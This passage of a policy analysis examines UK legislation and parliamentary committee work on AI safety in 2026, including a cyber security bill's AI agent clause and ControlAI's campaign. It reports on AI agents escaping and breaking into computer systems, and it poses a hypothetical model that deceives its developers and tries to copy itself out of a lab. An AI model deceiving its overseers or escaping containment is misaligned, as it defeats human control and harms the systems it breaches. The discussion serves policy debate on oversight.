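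If ministers thought the incident threatened national security, they could direct the energy company to isolate the model, as Narayan described in June. They might also direct the data centre to cut off the server running the copy. If that server was in another country, they would have to ask that country's government or the server's operator for help. Other energy companies using the same model would need separate directions.

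The AI agent clause would become useful after power was restored. If ministers had made the regulations, officials could inspect the company's records and test whether the agent would do the same thing again. They could look for a mistake by the energy company, a badly designed agent or a fault in the model. A fault in the model would matter most, because every other customer would have it too. If the regulations covered the developer, ministers could require it to co-operate, with a penalty if it refused.

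If the same thing happened in December 2026, the energy company would have only its duties under the 2018 rules. It would have to report the incident within 72 hours, but only if the electricity supply was significantly affected. If the agent had got into the control system and changed nothing important, the company might not have to report it. The regulator could inspect the company, but no cyber security rule would require the developer to take part.

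### Why a laboratory might fall outside

Now suppose an AI company in London is training a model much more capable than the one in the energy company's agent. The company has not sold the model to anyone. In testing, the model deceives its developers and tries to copy itself out of the building, but they stop it.

The bill would probably give ministers very little to act on. An AI laboratory is not an essential service, and the company is hard to treat as a critical supplier to an essential service if it has not supplied the model to one. The model has not compromised any system the bill is designed to protect. If the company trains the model in its own large data centre in the UK, duties would apply to the site, but the bill treats a data centre as the building, computing equipment, power, cooling and security. Ofcom could ask whether intruders or a power cut might disrupt the site, but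 the bill does not make it responsible for deciding whether the model is safe to train.

The trigger would, however, seem to be met if the model escaped and broke into the computer systems of a British hospital or power station, because that would compromise a protected system, possibly due to a loss of control. Officials could then inspect the laboratory only if ministers had defined the companies covered to include it. Even then, they would be investigating after an escape that tests before or during training might have prevented.

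Ministers could reasonably reply that a cyber security bill is the wrong place to regulate training. Officials designed this one around essential services, with regulators who understand electricity, water and transport. Ofgem, the energy regulator, has no particular expertise in training large AI models. The same limits make the clause a poor substitute for the frontier AI bill that Labour promised, which was intended to apply whether or not an essential service, such as a power station, used the model.

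### Whether the scope is narrow or worldwide

A government factsheet, *Agentic AI resilience measures*, presents the scope as narrow. Smith, writing for the news and opinion site UnHerd, says the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. Both are partly right, because only a narrow set of events would trigger the power, but it might reach companies in any country.

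The clause has a fairly narrow trigger. Ministers could not send inspectors to a company simply because it had built a powerful model or published an alarming test result. The clause also would not apply if an AI agent escaped in California but did no damage to a protected British system.

The possible reach is wide, as Smith says, but mainly because the bill as a whole already applied to foreign companies that provide relevant services in the UK. A British rule on essential services would have a gap if suppliers could avoid it by having their headquarters abroad. American cloud companies, for example, host a large share of the government's own systems.

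Smith argues more specifically that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, or a product built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), both the model and its developer could come within the bill's rules on critical suppliers. This is plausible for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because an energy company might depend on it every minute, and a failure at the developer could disrupt the electricity supply.

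Designating the developer of an open-weight model as a critical supplier is much less plausible. Under the bill as introduced, a critical supplier must supply the essential service directly and rely on its own computer systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must be capable of causing serious disruption. An energy company that has downloaded a model runs it on its own or rented machines. The developer may not know that the company is using the model, and a cyber attack on the developer would not stop it from running.

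Regulations under the AI agent clause could still apply to such developers if ministers defined the companies covered broadly enough. The factsheet may describe what the present government intends, but it does not bind the next one. If ministers want a narrow scope, they could write the main limits into the clause, for example by restricting testing to the agent involved in an incident and the model it runs on.

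Smith also warns that more regulation could delay British access to the best models. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, against 11% in the European Union. The UK had no law on frontier AI at the time, so its 7% must have other causes. The EU has a much more demanding law, and its figure is only four percentage points higher. This gives no reason to expect a mass withdrawal over a power to investigate incidents, although regulation could still have a substantial effect if companies delay the models that matter most.

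Britain can also lose access without passing any law, as the American export controls showed in June. Smith is right that British defenders need good models, but a country that depends on foreign models has more reason to examine one that has just broken into its electricity network.

### How much scrutiny the clause had

Smith's claim about scrutiny is better supported. The government tabled the clause on 19 October and peers agreed to it seven days later. MPs had finished with the bill in June, and peers had completed their detailed examination in September. Two Lords committees that look for excessive ministerial powers had reported on the bill in July, before the clause existed. The government's impact assessment from May could not have covered it either.

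This matters more because the clause creates a new kind of power over a new kind of company and leaves its most important definitions for later. A Commons committee could have asked AI developers, energy companies and AISI how they expected it to work. Instead, peers had about a week to read it while also considering the rest of the bill.

Smith goes too far, though, in suggesting that the debate on 26 October was likely to be the only real chance for either House to examine the clause. The bill began in the Commons, so the clause cannot become law until MPs also agree to it. They usually have only a few hours to consider all the Lords' changes, but they can debate this one and propose amendments to it.

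Both Houses would still have to approve the regulations, but this is a weak check because the Commons has not rejected any since 1979. The consultation with industry may do more to improve the definitions. Ministers could make it more useful by publishing draft regulations alongside the consultation, so that MPs, peers and people outside the industry could comment before the regulations were finalised.

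The government had some reason to hurry, because the summer's incidents had exposed a gap and the next suitable bill might have been a year or more away. But ministers had known about the break-ins since at least early September, when the bill was still in committee. A short clause tabled then would have had a much better hearing.

October's amendments also included a change MPs had sought in June, to restrict which countries regulators can share information with. Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had tried to bar sharing with countries that could not guarantee a fair trial, but the Commons rejected his amendment by 246 votes to 162. The government now proposed limiting international sharing to countries in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That would rule out China and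 the United Arab Emirates, two of the countries he had named. An amendment that is defeated or never put to a vote can therefore still lead ministers to write their own.

### After third reading

The Lords gave the bill its third reading on 2 November, and it returned to the Commons with the peers' changes. It had evidently not passed by 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office promised to pass it with a further amendment. By then, ministers could add one only as part of the exchange of amendments between the two Houses. Nothing suggests that the bill received Royal Assent in the first week of December, though the remaining steps can happen quickly once the Houses agree.

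So none of the bill's new duties was in force. Essential services were still following the 2018 regulations, which do not mention AI agents. Ministers had no power to give directions under Part 4 or to have an escaped agent tested.

The bill will come into force in phases after Royal Assent, according to the trade body ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*. To use the AI agent clause, ministers will have to consult companies, settle the definitions, write the regulations and get them through both Houses. They are unlikely to finish much before the middle of 2027. Powers of this kind usually allow ministers to make regulations without requiring them to, so a government that lost interest could leave the clause unused.

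## Committee reports calling for AI legislation

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill leaves most activity inside AI laboratories unregulated. In the autumn of 2026, two select committees concluded that the UK needs new law on AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, asked in September for a wide-ranging AI bill. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's protection against dangerous AI. Both committees want legal duties to replace voluntary promises, but they worry about mostly different harms. Neither made a ban on superintelligence a main recommendation.

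### What the human rights committee heard

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began an inquiry in July 2025 into whether existing law could protect human rights from AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions, according to its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee's special adviser was Karen Yeung, a Birmingham University professor who specialises in law, ethics and computing.

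Many of the witnesses were lawyers or civil liberties campaigners. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), the transcript of one October session, lists Amnesty International UK, Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and Glitch, a charity that campaigns against online abuse. Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* reports that witnesses warned the government's approach would not deal with harms that AI can repeat on a very large scale.

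On 4 February 2026, regulators told the committee that new legal powers would not be enough by themselves, and that they needed more money and closer co-operation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, and none deals only with AI.

The committee's main finding was that the law puts responsibility in the wrong place. It mostly applies when someone uses an AI system, and large developers can pass liability on to their customers. For example, the committee heard about software wrongly picking out workers for disciplinary action. Those workers can complain about their employer, which may not know how the software reached its conclusions, but the company that built it may owe them nothing.

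### The AI bill it asked for

Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counted 20 recommendations. The committee's own summary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), sets out the main ones:

- The bill should grade duties by risk, so that low-risk systems face few requirements.
- It should ban some uses outright, after a public consultation on which ones. The committee suggested subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling or biometric data. Rijo adds software that claims to infer people's emotions.
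- Companies should need approval before they use other high-risk systems.
- Everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI should have to take reasonable care to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights.
- Organisations should have to tell people when AI plays a part in decisions that significantly affect them. Putting a person nominally in charge of an automated decision should not be enough to satisfy the law.
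- A single independent regulator should oversee the system, with power to set codes of practice and punish breaches.

This design closely resembles the European Union's AI Act, which also sorts AI by risk and bans a short list of uses, so ministers could copy or improve on that law. But the bill would be very large, so ministers' objection to an "all-encompassing" law applies to it as it did to Lord Holmes's bill.

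A single regulator would help people with complaints, who at present may have to work out which of 13 bodies to approach. It would not solve the shortage of specialists that the regulators described. The new body would compete for those specialists with AISI and the existing regulators, so without extra money it might only shift the shortage from one body to another.

### What it said about superintelligence

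Members did hear about the danger that concerns ControlAI. Lord Alton, the crossbencher who chaired the early hearings, recalls in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* (2025) that he quoted warnings from Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton about existential threats from AI. One session included a researcher from LawZero, the AI safety organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded. Members asked about existential risk at the final session on 25 February, when they questioned Meta, Microsoft and the AI minister (Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*).

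Very little of this reached the conclusions of the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The report's summary does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, and no chapter or section is about any of them. The committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. It even gave the government some credit for reducing risks to national security, the area of danger described in the campaign statement.

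The committee could have gone further within its remit, because human rights law requires states to protect life. One reason it did not may be that it finished taking evidence before the summer's break-ins by AI agents. It said it might return to the subject because so much had happened since.

The committee's report came closest to the campaign's concerns on testing. Regulators cannot examine an AI system before release or block one that poses an unacceptable risk, and AISI has no statutory powers. The committee also wanted the UK to seek a place in international agreements on AI safety. A bill that closed those gaps would help with frontier models as well as biased software.

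Alex Sobel had become chair by the time the committee finished. In a LabourList article the previous December, he had emphasised a narrow law but also called for an AI bill "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal". He introduced his own bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and the committee ordered its report to be printed the next day. The report does not endorse his bill or list superintelligence among the suggested prohibitions, and Sobel did not mention superintelligence in his published comment. He may never have asked his colleagues to include it.

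### How the business committee took evidence

The business committee moved much faster. On 22 September it published letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence, and it heard from them on 13 October. It agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, four weeks later, though it could also draw on evidence from an earlier inquiry into AI and the workforce.

The order of the witnesses on 13 October was well chosen, because MPs could put the critics' points to the companies straight away. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists four critics and independent experts first: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project; the AI researcher Aengus Lynch; Steven Adler, who also used to work at OpenAI; and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientific officer.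 Representatives of the four companies came next. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, a Conservative peer who was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street.

The last panel consisted of AISI's director and two senior civil servants. They could explain government policy, but only a minister could have promised to change it, and no minister was listed.

*AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reported the most striking claim in the press. A former OpenAI researcher told MPs about an Anthropic employee who put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at five per cent. That is one person's account of another person's guess, and it would be a poor basis for a law. The committee did not need it, because the gaps it later identified also affect the risk of cyber attacks and biological weapons, and so would matter even if the true figure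 were close to zero.

### Access to models

The second of the ten gaps is the lack of a statutory right to examine models. AISI relies on companies' permission to test new models before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said voluntary co-operation cannot guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

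A right of access would be useful only if the law defined access. An evaluator who can only type questions into a finished product learns much less than one who can test a version without its safeguards. A company could also hand over a model two days before launch and claim to have complied. Parliament would have to set a minimum testing period and minimum conditions, or give a regulator the power to set them.

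The committee admitted that most of the best models come from firms based in the US and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could still make access for testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as it sets safety rules for imported cars. Ministers under Keir Starmer reportedly explored and then dropped similar compulsory testing. A company might respond by selling elsewhere first, so the tests should be quick, but access should not depend on the company's goodwill.

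### Training and use inside the company

The fourth gap the committee identifies is that the UK has insufficient controls on training, internal use and containment (keeping a model from reaching systems it should not). Companies use new models internally, for example to write code or carry out research, before they sell them, so tests before release come too late for some dangers.

This gap probably matters most for superintelligence. The agents that escaped over the summer were in testing or development, and AISI has told the Prime Minister that companies are using AI to build their next models. A system that escaped during training could cause damage before anyone submitted it for approval. Controls might require a company to isolate a model while testing it, keep records of what it does, and prove that staff can shut it down.

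It is also the hardest gap for the UK to close alone, because such controls, like a British ban, would apply to Google DeepMind's work in London but not to a training run in California whose results are never sold.

### Incident reporting and the power to stop

The sixth gap, the lack of mandatory incident reporting, should be the easiest to close. Reporting an incident need not delay a product, and it costs little compared with training a model. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked the companies whether they would accept a duty to report deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and evidence that human control may be failing. Such a duty would cover a model that tried to copy itself out of a London laboratory before staff stopped it, a case the cyber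 security bill would probably miss.

The law would need a threshold for what counts, such as behaviour that surprised the developers or got past a safeguard they relied on. Researchers deliberately provoke models into deceiving them, and a company that reported every instance would send officials too many test results to handle. Dame Chi Onwurah had already written to Narayan on 4 September, for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, to ask what reporting requirements existed and whether he thought them adequate, so committees with different remits have identified the same weakness.

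The seventh gap is the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment. Without one, AISI could find that a model was dangerous but be unable to keep it off the market. The cyber security bill would not fill this gap, because ministers could direct an energy company to isolate the model but could not stop the developer from releasing it to everyone else.

A power to halt deployment would also differ from Sobel's kill switch amendment, which was for emergencies already under way. Ministers could use the power before anyone was harmed, but they would have to act on a forecast. If the forecast was wrong, a company whose launch was halted would have a fair grievance, so a quick right of appeal would help. To deal with loss of control, the power would also need to cover models used only inside a company, because halting a release would not affect them.

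### The other six gaps

The remaining gaps are mostly about standards, evidence and what happens after something goes wrong. The committee supplied the headings, and the right-hand column explains why each gap matters.

| Gap | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| I. No definition of acceptable harms and risks | An inspector with access to a model has no legal standard to judge it against |
| III. No independent verification of safety claims | The public has to trust a company's description of its own tests |
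| V. No requirement for evidence of safety before release | Officials have to show that a model is dangerous, when the developer knows far more about it |
| VIII. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | A company cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it |
| IX. Inadequate liability and redress | Someone harmed by a faulty model may have nobody to claim against |
| X. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Employees often learn about a danger first and may lose their jobs if they report it |

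The first gap affects most of the others, because a power to stop a model is hard to use fairly until someone has decided how much risk is too much. The committee said that the government, accountable to Parliament, should make this decision. The decision is political as well as technical, and each company currently makes it for its own models.

The eighth gap has become more pressing because Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt. A British law could stop a company in Cambridge from publishing a dangerous model. If the model were published in China, the law could make some uses of it illegal in Britain but could not stop people there from downloading it.

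### Five approaches and an international convention

The committee set out five approaches that "may be necessary" together, as it did not think any single law would be enough. They were targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international co-operation leading to a convention.

Targeted rules, a general duty, digital rights and criminal penalties have different weaknesses, which is the best argument for combining them. Targeted rules can be precise, but they cover only the dangers their drafters foresaw, while a general duty also covers unexpected ones. British employers have had a general duty since 1974 to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors can enforce it without a separate rule for every machine. That duty works partly because courts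 and inspectors know what a well-run factory looks like, and nobody has that much experience of frontier AI. Digital rights would help people after an AI system had treated them unfairly, so they overlap most with the work of the rights committee. Criminal penalties might deter a hacker but would do nothing about an AI agent that caused damage with no criminal directing it.

The committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. This is a weaker request than the rights committee's call for a dedicated AI bill, and it would be easier for ministers to meet because they could do so by publishing a document. But several of the gaps could not be closed without legislation, because a strategy cannot create statutory powers.

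The convention is at an earlier stage than the domestic proposals. The committee published a call for evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention on AI safety and security during its G20 presidency in 2027. This is more ambitious than Burnham's proposal so far, which is for principles that countries would sign up to, because a convention is normally a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. A year is very little time to agree one, since the G20 works by consensus and includes the US, China and Russia. An agreement to share reports of serious incidents might be possible in a year, but a treaty that limited AI training would almost certainly take longer.

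The committee presented all this as a way to help the economy. It cited estimates that AI could add as much as £38 billion a year to economic output, which would make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Those figures assume that AI raises productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points, the top of a range that starts at 0.4. By the same arithmetic, a rise of 0.4 points would add about £12 billion a year. The estimates don't show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

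### How the demands compare

The table sets the two committees' proposals beside the campaign statement and the ban that ControlAI drafted.

| | Campaign statement | Rights committee | Business committee | ControlAI's draft ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Security risks from superintelligence | Discrimination, privacy and remedies | Safety and security of frontier AI | Superintelligence and the steps towards it |
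| Systems covered | The most powerful | AI in general, graded by risk | Mainly frontier AI | Superintelligence and its precursors |
| Checks before release | Not specified | Prior approval for high-risk systems | Access to models and evidence of safety | Inspection and testing by officials |
| Duties during development | Not specified | Care to prevent risks to human rights | Controls on training and internal use | Precautions set by ministers |
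| Prohibitions | None | Uses incompatible with human rights | Power to halt deployment | Superintelligence and automated AI research |
| International action | None | Agreements on AI safety | A convention, starting from the G20 | A worldwide prohibition |

All four would place legal duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. A government that carried out either committee's main proposals would meet the campaign statement's request and go well beyond it. Statutory access to frontier models might be enough to meet the request by itself.

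The rights committee's other proposals mostly concern harms that the campaign leaves out. Software that profiles prisoners or recognises faces in the street is usually specialised AI, the kind that the statement praises. A law that only met the statement's demands could leave such software unregulated. A ban on facial recognition, meanwhile, would not slow the development of superintelligence.

The business committee is much closer to ControlAI's position. It named loss of control as a risk that may grow faster than the country's ability to manage it, although the summary of its report does not use the word "superintelligence". Its proposed controls on training resemble the precautions in ControlAI's draft. The main difference is that under a ban, Parliament would decide in advance that nobody may build superintelligence, whereas ministers with controls on training and a power to stop dangerous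 models could reach the same result or choose not to. People who think superintelligence might one day be safe will prefer that flexibility, but supporters of a ban have reason to worry that a minister under pressure from a large company may wait too long.

### Objections and dissent

The companies' clearest public argument at the rights inquiry was that AI crosses borders. Computer Weekly reported that executives from Meta and Microsoft said they would welcome more consistent global standards. This is reasonable, since a developer facing 50 different testing regimes would waste a lot of effort. It also suits the companies, which would remain free of British duties during the years it takes to agree global standards. ControlAI also wants international rules, but it does not want Britain to wait for them.

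Narayan gave evidence, apparently in the same session, and told members that the UK would benefit from AI only "if people adopt it with trust", according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. The business committee later based its case for legislation on almost the same premise. The minister and the committee therefore mainly disagree about whether voluntary arrangements can build that trust.

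Both committees could have tested the case against new law more thoroughly. The business committee's panels on 13 October included no trade body, small AI company or economist who could have estimated the cost of regulation, which left that side of the argument to four very large firms. The rights committee did hear from the head of Locai Labs, a British AI company.

ControlAI was not on the business committee's witness list for 13 October, nor was it among the campaigners, lawyers, regulators and technology companies at the rights committee's main hearings on AI between October 2025 and February 2026. It may still have sent written evidence, as organisations often do. The two inquiries at least show that MPs and peers could reach similar conclusions about voluntary commitments after hearing oral evidence from others.

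Neither committee shows signs of a serious split. Labour members made up half of the 12 on the rights committee and seven of the 11 on the business committee, and the rest were Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and one crossbencher. Members who disagree with a report's wording can force votes, which the formal minutes record. The minutes in *Guardrails for growth* fill one page, which leaves little room for a long dispute. So Labour backbenchers on both committees seem to have been willing to join opposition members in criticising their own government's approach.

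### The government's response

Ministers should normally reply to a committee's report within two months, but they do not have to accept its recommendations. They face no formal penalty for replying late, although the delay may embarrass them and the chair may write to them again.

The government's reply to the rights committee was due on 14 November. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 17 November and posted on the group's website on 1 December, told Burnham that the government had not replied. The signatories feared that the silence reflected a wider neglect of human rights in AI policy. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed "with no commitments". Both groups are campaigning for an AI bill, so their explanation for the delay deserves some caution, but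 the missed deadline is a fact. The change of government in July and the abolition of the technology department may have contributed, but they are a weak excuse because Narayan held the AI brief before and after these changes.

The business committee's report came out on 18 November, so the government's reply is not due until mid-January 2027. Burnham partly answered it on 30 November, when he set out his four principles. Byrne told him that they echoed many of the committee's own.

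Some of Burnham's principles match the gaps. He said that developers should report incidents rapidly (the sixth gap) and that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories (the third). He also wanted to keep powerful models away from "bad actors", a concern behind the eighth. But he offered these principles as a starting point for talks with other countries and did not propose putting any of them into British law. They also did not cover liability or whistleblowers.

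Byrne then said that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would really go along with the principles. Burnham described his conversations with them. A company may have good reasons to redact a document, such as hiding a security weakness from hackers, but under a voluntary system nobody outside the company can insist on checking.

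On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing before release. He runs the department that Byrne's committee scrutinises, so his remarks strongly suggest that the formal reply will reject it too. Ministers could still accept a duty to report incidents, which fits the Prime Minister's principles and would be much less likely to make Britain lose access to American models.

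## How far signatories went, and what the campaign can be credited with

At least 25 of the 88 MPs and peers on ControlAI's list in May 2026 have done more than sign its statement. They account for much of what Parliament has said about superintelligence, and ControlAI helped several of them directly. The evidence that the campaign changed government policy is much weaker. Ministers acted after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and they cited those incidents, official advice and conversations with AI companies as their reasons.

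### What signatories did

The table matches ControlAI's public list against the members known to have taken each step on the scale of commitment.

| Step | Listed signatories confirmed | Who may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Asking or speaking | 22 (18 peers and 4 MPs) | Two unnamed members who asked written questions, and some Commons speakers |
| Signing the letter for Sobel's bill | 4 | Most of the 70 or more people who signed it |
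| Sponsoring a bill or amendment | 6 | Seven backers of the kill switch amendment, and any co-sponsors of Sobel's bill |
| Voting for a ban or a kill switch | 0 | Nobody, because neither House has voted on one |

These figures are minimums, and the one for the letter is probably far too low. Stan names four people from the May list who signed the letter: Lord Butler, Lord Goldsmith, John McDonnell and Baroness Foster. The true number could be from four to about 70. An MP who introduces a Ten Minute Rule bill can name up to 11 supporters, but press reports of Sobel's bill name only him. Of the 12 MPs behind the kill switch amendment, Sobel, McDonnell, Sir Desmond Swayne and Ben Lake were on the list and Iqbal Mohamed was not. The other two sponsors in the table, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, are peers who proposed changes to the same bill.

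Signatories gave nine of the 12 speeches in the first Lords debate on 8 January. On 29 January they gave four of the ten, and all four supported a moratorium, but only one other speaker did. Baroness Eaton and Lord Robathan, who asked written questions in late 2025, were both on the list of signatories by May, though they may have signed after asking.

Peers were much more active than MPs, but they also had more chances, with two debates specifically about advanced AI. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, Dawn Butler, a signatory, chaired the main Commons debate, so she had to stay neutral. The 32 signatories in the devolved legislatures could do none of these things at Westminster. Anyone who has joined the government since signing could not publicly back a ban that ministers oppose.

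Some of the most persistent pressure came from people who had not signed. Liam Byrne and Dame Chi Onwurah, whose committees questioned ministers and companies, are not on the May list. Neither are Melanie Ward and Luke Myer, the Labour MPs who argued for shutdown powers in June. Signing is therefore a poor guide to who will press the issue, at least in the Commons.

### Eight signatories

Alex Sobel has done the most. He quoted the campaign statement in LabourList in December 2025, tabled the kill switch amendment on 18 March 2026 and introduced his bill in September. Well before the summer's break-ins, he told the *Telegraph* that superintelligent AI outside human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts", a remark that ControlAI reproduces beside the amendment.

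Lord Hunt's known work on the subject took place within four days in January, when he asked an oral question and then opened the debate on an international moratorium. Other peers took up his points both times, but the minister never gave him a clear answer.

Lord Fairfax asked for more than anyone else in January. He closed by quoting W. B. Yeats and asking ministers to show "conviction and passionate intensity" (Hansard, 2026). He sat as a hereditary peer, so if he has been silent since the spring, he may have lost his seat.

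Baroness Berger questioned a minister in February and by July was speaking for the campaign in the press. After OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, she told Ahmed that she "could not believe how far down" she had to scroll to find the news. Her aims are broader than ControlAI's, because she also wants heavy investment in British AI.

Lord Goldsmith is one of the few signatories with a record covering ten months, though each step he took was small. He signed in November 2025, and City AM named him among the leaders of the push for regulation that December. He called for a prohibition in the January debate, signed the September letter and asked ministers about international regulation on the day the letter was dated.

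Viscount Camrose spoke on 8 January and questioned a minister on 26 January. Both times he wanted the UK to help other countries reach agreement, for example on a definition of AGI. His name does not appear in reports of the September letter. He may have signed it anyway, but as a former AI minister who prefers testing and off switches, he could reasonably support the statement without backing a ban.

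Neither Sir John Whittingdale nor Baroness Evans, a former Leader of the Lords, is confirmed to have done anything beyond adding their names to the campaign. ControlAI features Whittingdale prominently on its UK page. Evans did not speak in either January debate. Either may have signed the letter or raised the matter privately with a minister. Their names still help the campaign, because a backbencher deciding whether to sign may be reassured that a former Cabinet minister already has.

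### ControlAI's claims about its influence

ControlAI describes its work fairly modestly, saying that it advises parliamentarians on legislation, amendments and debates, and that it has briefed the Prime Minister's office. Its allies credit it with more. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza says the group "spearheaded" the two Lords debates and the kill switch amendment, and prompted 20 public statements about extinction risk.

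There is good evidence that ControlAI helped. Four peers acknowledged its help in the January debates, Sobel worked with it on the amendment, and Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI drew up his bill. Members would gain little by inventing such help, and some might prefer to hide it.

It is harder to say whether the debates would have happened without ControlAI. Fairfax and Clement-Jones were interested in AI long before the campaign, and Clement-Jones declared in February that he advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI regulation (Hansard (2026)). Members who already worried about AI were probably also more willing to meet ControlAI. PauseAI also helped the December Commons debate go ahead.

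Even so, lgonza is probably right that ControlAI was the main reason so many parliamentarians spoke about extinction. The quotations that speakers had in common on 8 January suggest this, as does the fact that only one member of the US Congress is known to have signed a comparable statement before the campaign began. Without the group, Parliament would probably have held a debate or two about AI safety, with members saying much less about superintelligence.

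None of this shows an effect on the government. The study describes the campaign as a sequence of outreach, briefing, signature, public statement and parliamentary action, with no stage at which ministers change their minds. ControlAI did try to reach ministers. By mid-May it was telling MPs that it had written a "surgical" AI bill and presented it to No. 10, and a version of its draft banning superintelligence was online by 22 May. Keir Starmer was Prime Minister at the time. Andy Burnham replaced him two months later, and there is no public sign that either adopted any of the text.

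### What moved ministers in the autumn

The order of events narrows down the explanations.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Government position |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Sobel tables the kill switch amendment | – |
| 20 May | MPs question Narayan about AI | The cyber security bill is "under review" |
| 16 June | MPs debate the amendment | The bill already gives ministers enough power |
| 16 July | Peers ask about AI legislation | A deregulatory bill will help AI grow |
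| 20–26 July | Burnham takes office; OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face attack | The AI minister will attend cabinet |
| 7 September | – | Narayan reports the incidents and considers new guidance or a code |
| 8 September | Sobel introduces his bill | No to a ban, but ministers are "exploring" narrower action |
| 11 September | More than 70 members sign the letter | – |
| 12–19 October | – | Ministers consider changing the cyber security bill, then table the AI agent clause |
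| 28–29 November | Burnham speaks to two AI company leaders; AISI writes to him | – |
| 30 November | Burnham appears before the Liaison Committee | Countries must agree that humans stay in control |

The government's tone changed between mid-July and early September, when Parliament was mostly in recess. The September letter came too late to cause that first change. Figueiredo reported ministers' interest in "targeted" measures on the day Sobel introduced his bill, so the letter did not prompt that either.

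The break-ins fit the timing well, and they also fit what ministers said and did. In his October statement, Narayan referred to his September account of the incidents and said the country must prepare for agents that "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". A week later the government proposed a clause about losing oversight or control of an agent. After a summer of escapes, a government would want a power to investigate them rather than Sobel's power to shut down data centres.

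Burnham took office in the same week as OpenAI's disclosure, so later changes in policy may have been due to the new Prime Minister rather than the disclosure. He reorganised responsibility for AI within days, but he does not seem to have arrived with a plan for AI safety. Writing in his first week for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) said his challenge would be to balance domestic priorities against a sharpening geopolitical environment. Narayan, who held the AI brief under both Prime Ministers, told MPs in June that the bill gave ministers the power they needed, but by October he was looking for more. The break-ins explain that change better than the new Prime Minister does, though working under a new Prime Minister may have made it easier for Narayan to admit it.

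Public warnings by AI laboratory staff seem to have influenced backbenchers more than ministers. The September letter came soon after an Anthropic researcher's estimate of the extinction risk. According to Davies, Ben Lake cited a former Anthropic engineer before his November debate, who thought superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence within the decade. Narayan's October statement mentions no such warning.

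When Burnham referred to the laboratories in November, he meant the people running them as well as their research. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. "Even they are becoming worried", he told the committee, according to the transcript published by Byrne. He said his intervention had come from those conversations, from AISI and from talks with other leaders.

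Self reports that AISI told him there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was under way. This is a strong argument for acting early, and it probably explains the urgency of Burnham's language. But it cannot explain the AI agent clause, which the government had tabled six weeks before. By January, AISI had also warned of an irreversible loss of control, and Hunt quoted that warning to a minister that month with little effect. Ministers seem to have taken such advice more seriously once they had seen agents escape.

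Cyber attacks added to the pressure. Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. One recent target was the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and a Prime Minister would find an attack on a government department hard to ignore whatever he thought of superintelligence.

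### The best case for an effect on policy

Burnham did not mention ControlAI or the parliamentarians' letter in his explanation on 30 November. This is only weak evidence that the campaign had no effect, because he had little reason to credit a group whose main demand his government had refused.

The cyber security bill is some evidence that the campaign had influence. Sobel's amendment to it raised loss of control four months before OpenAI's disclosure, and MPs had debated the amendment by the time ministers needed a bill for their own clause. Officials who had prepared Narayan's reply in June must already have considered how the bill applied to AI, and the amendment may have saved them time in October. However, an MP with no known link to the campaign had also asked about AI and the bill in May, and any official looking for a suitable bill would have found this one quickly.

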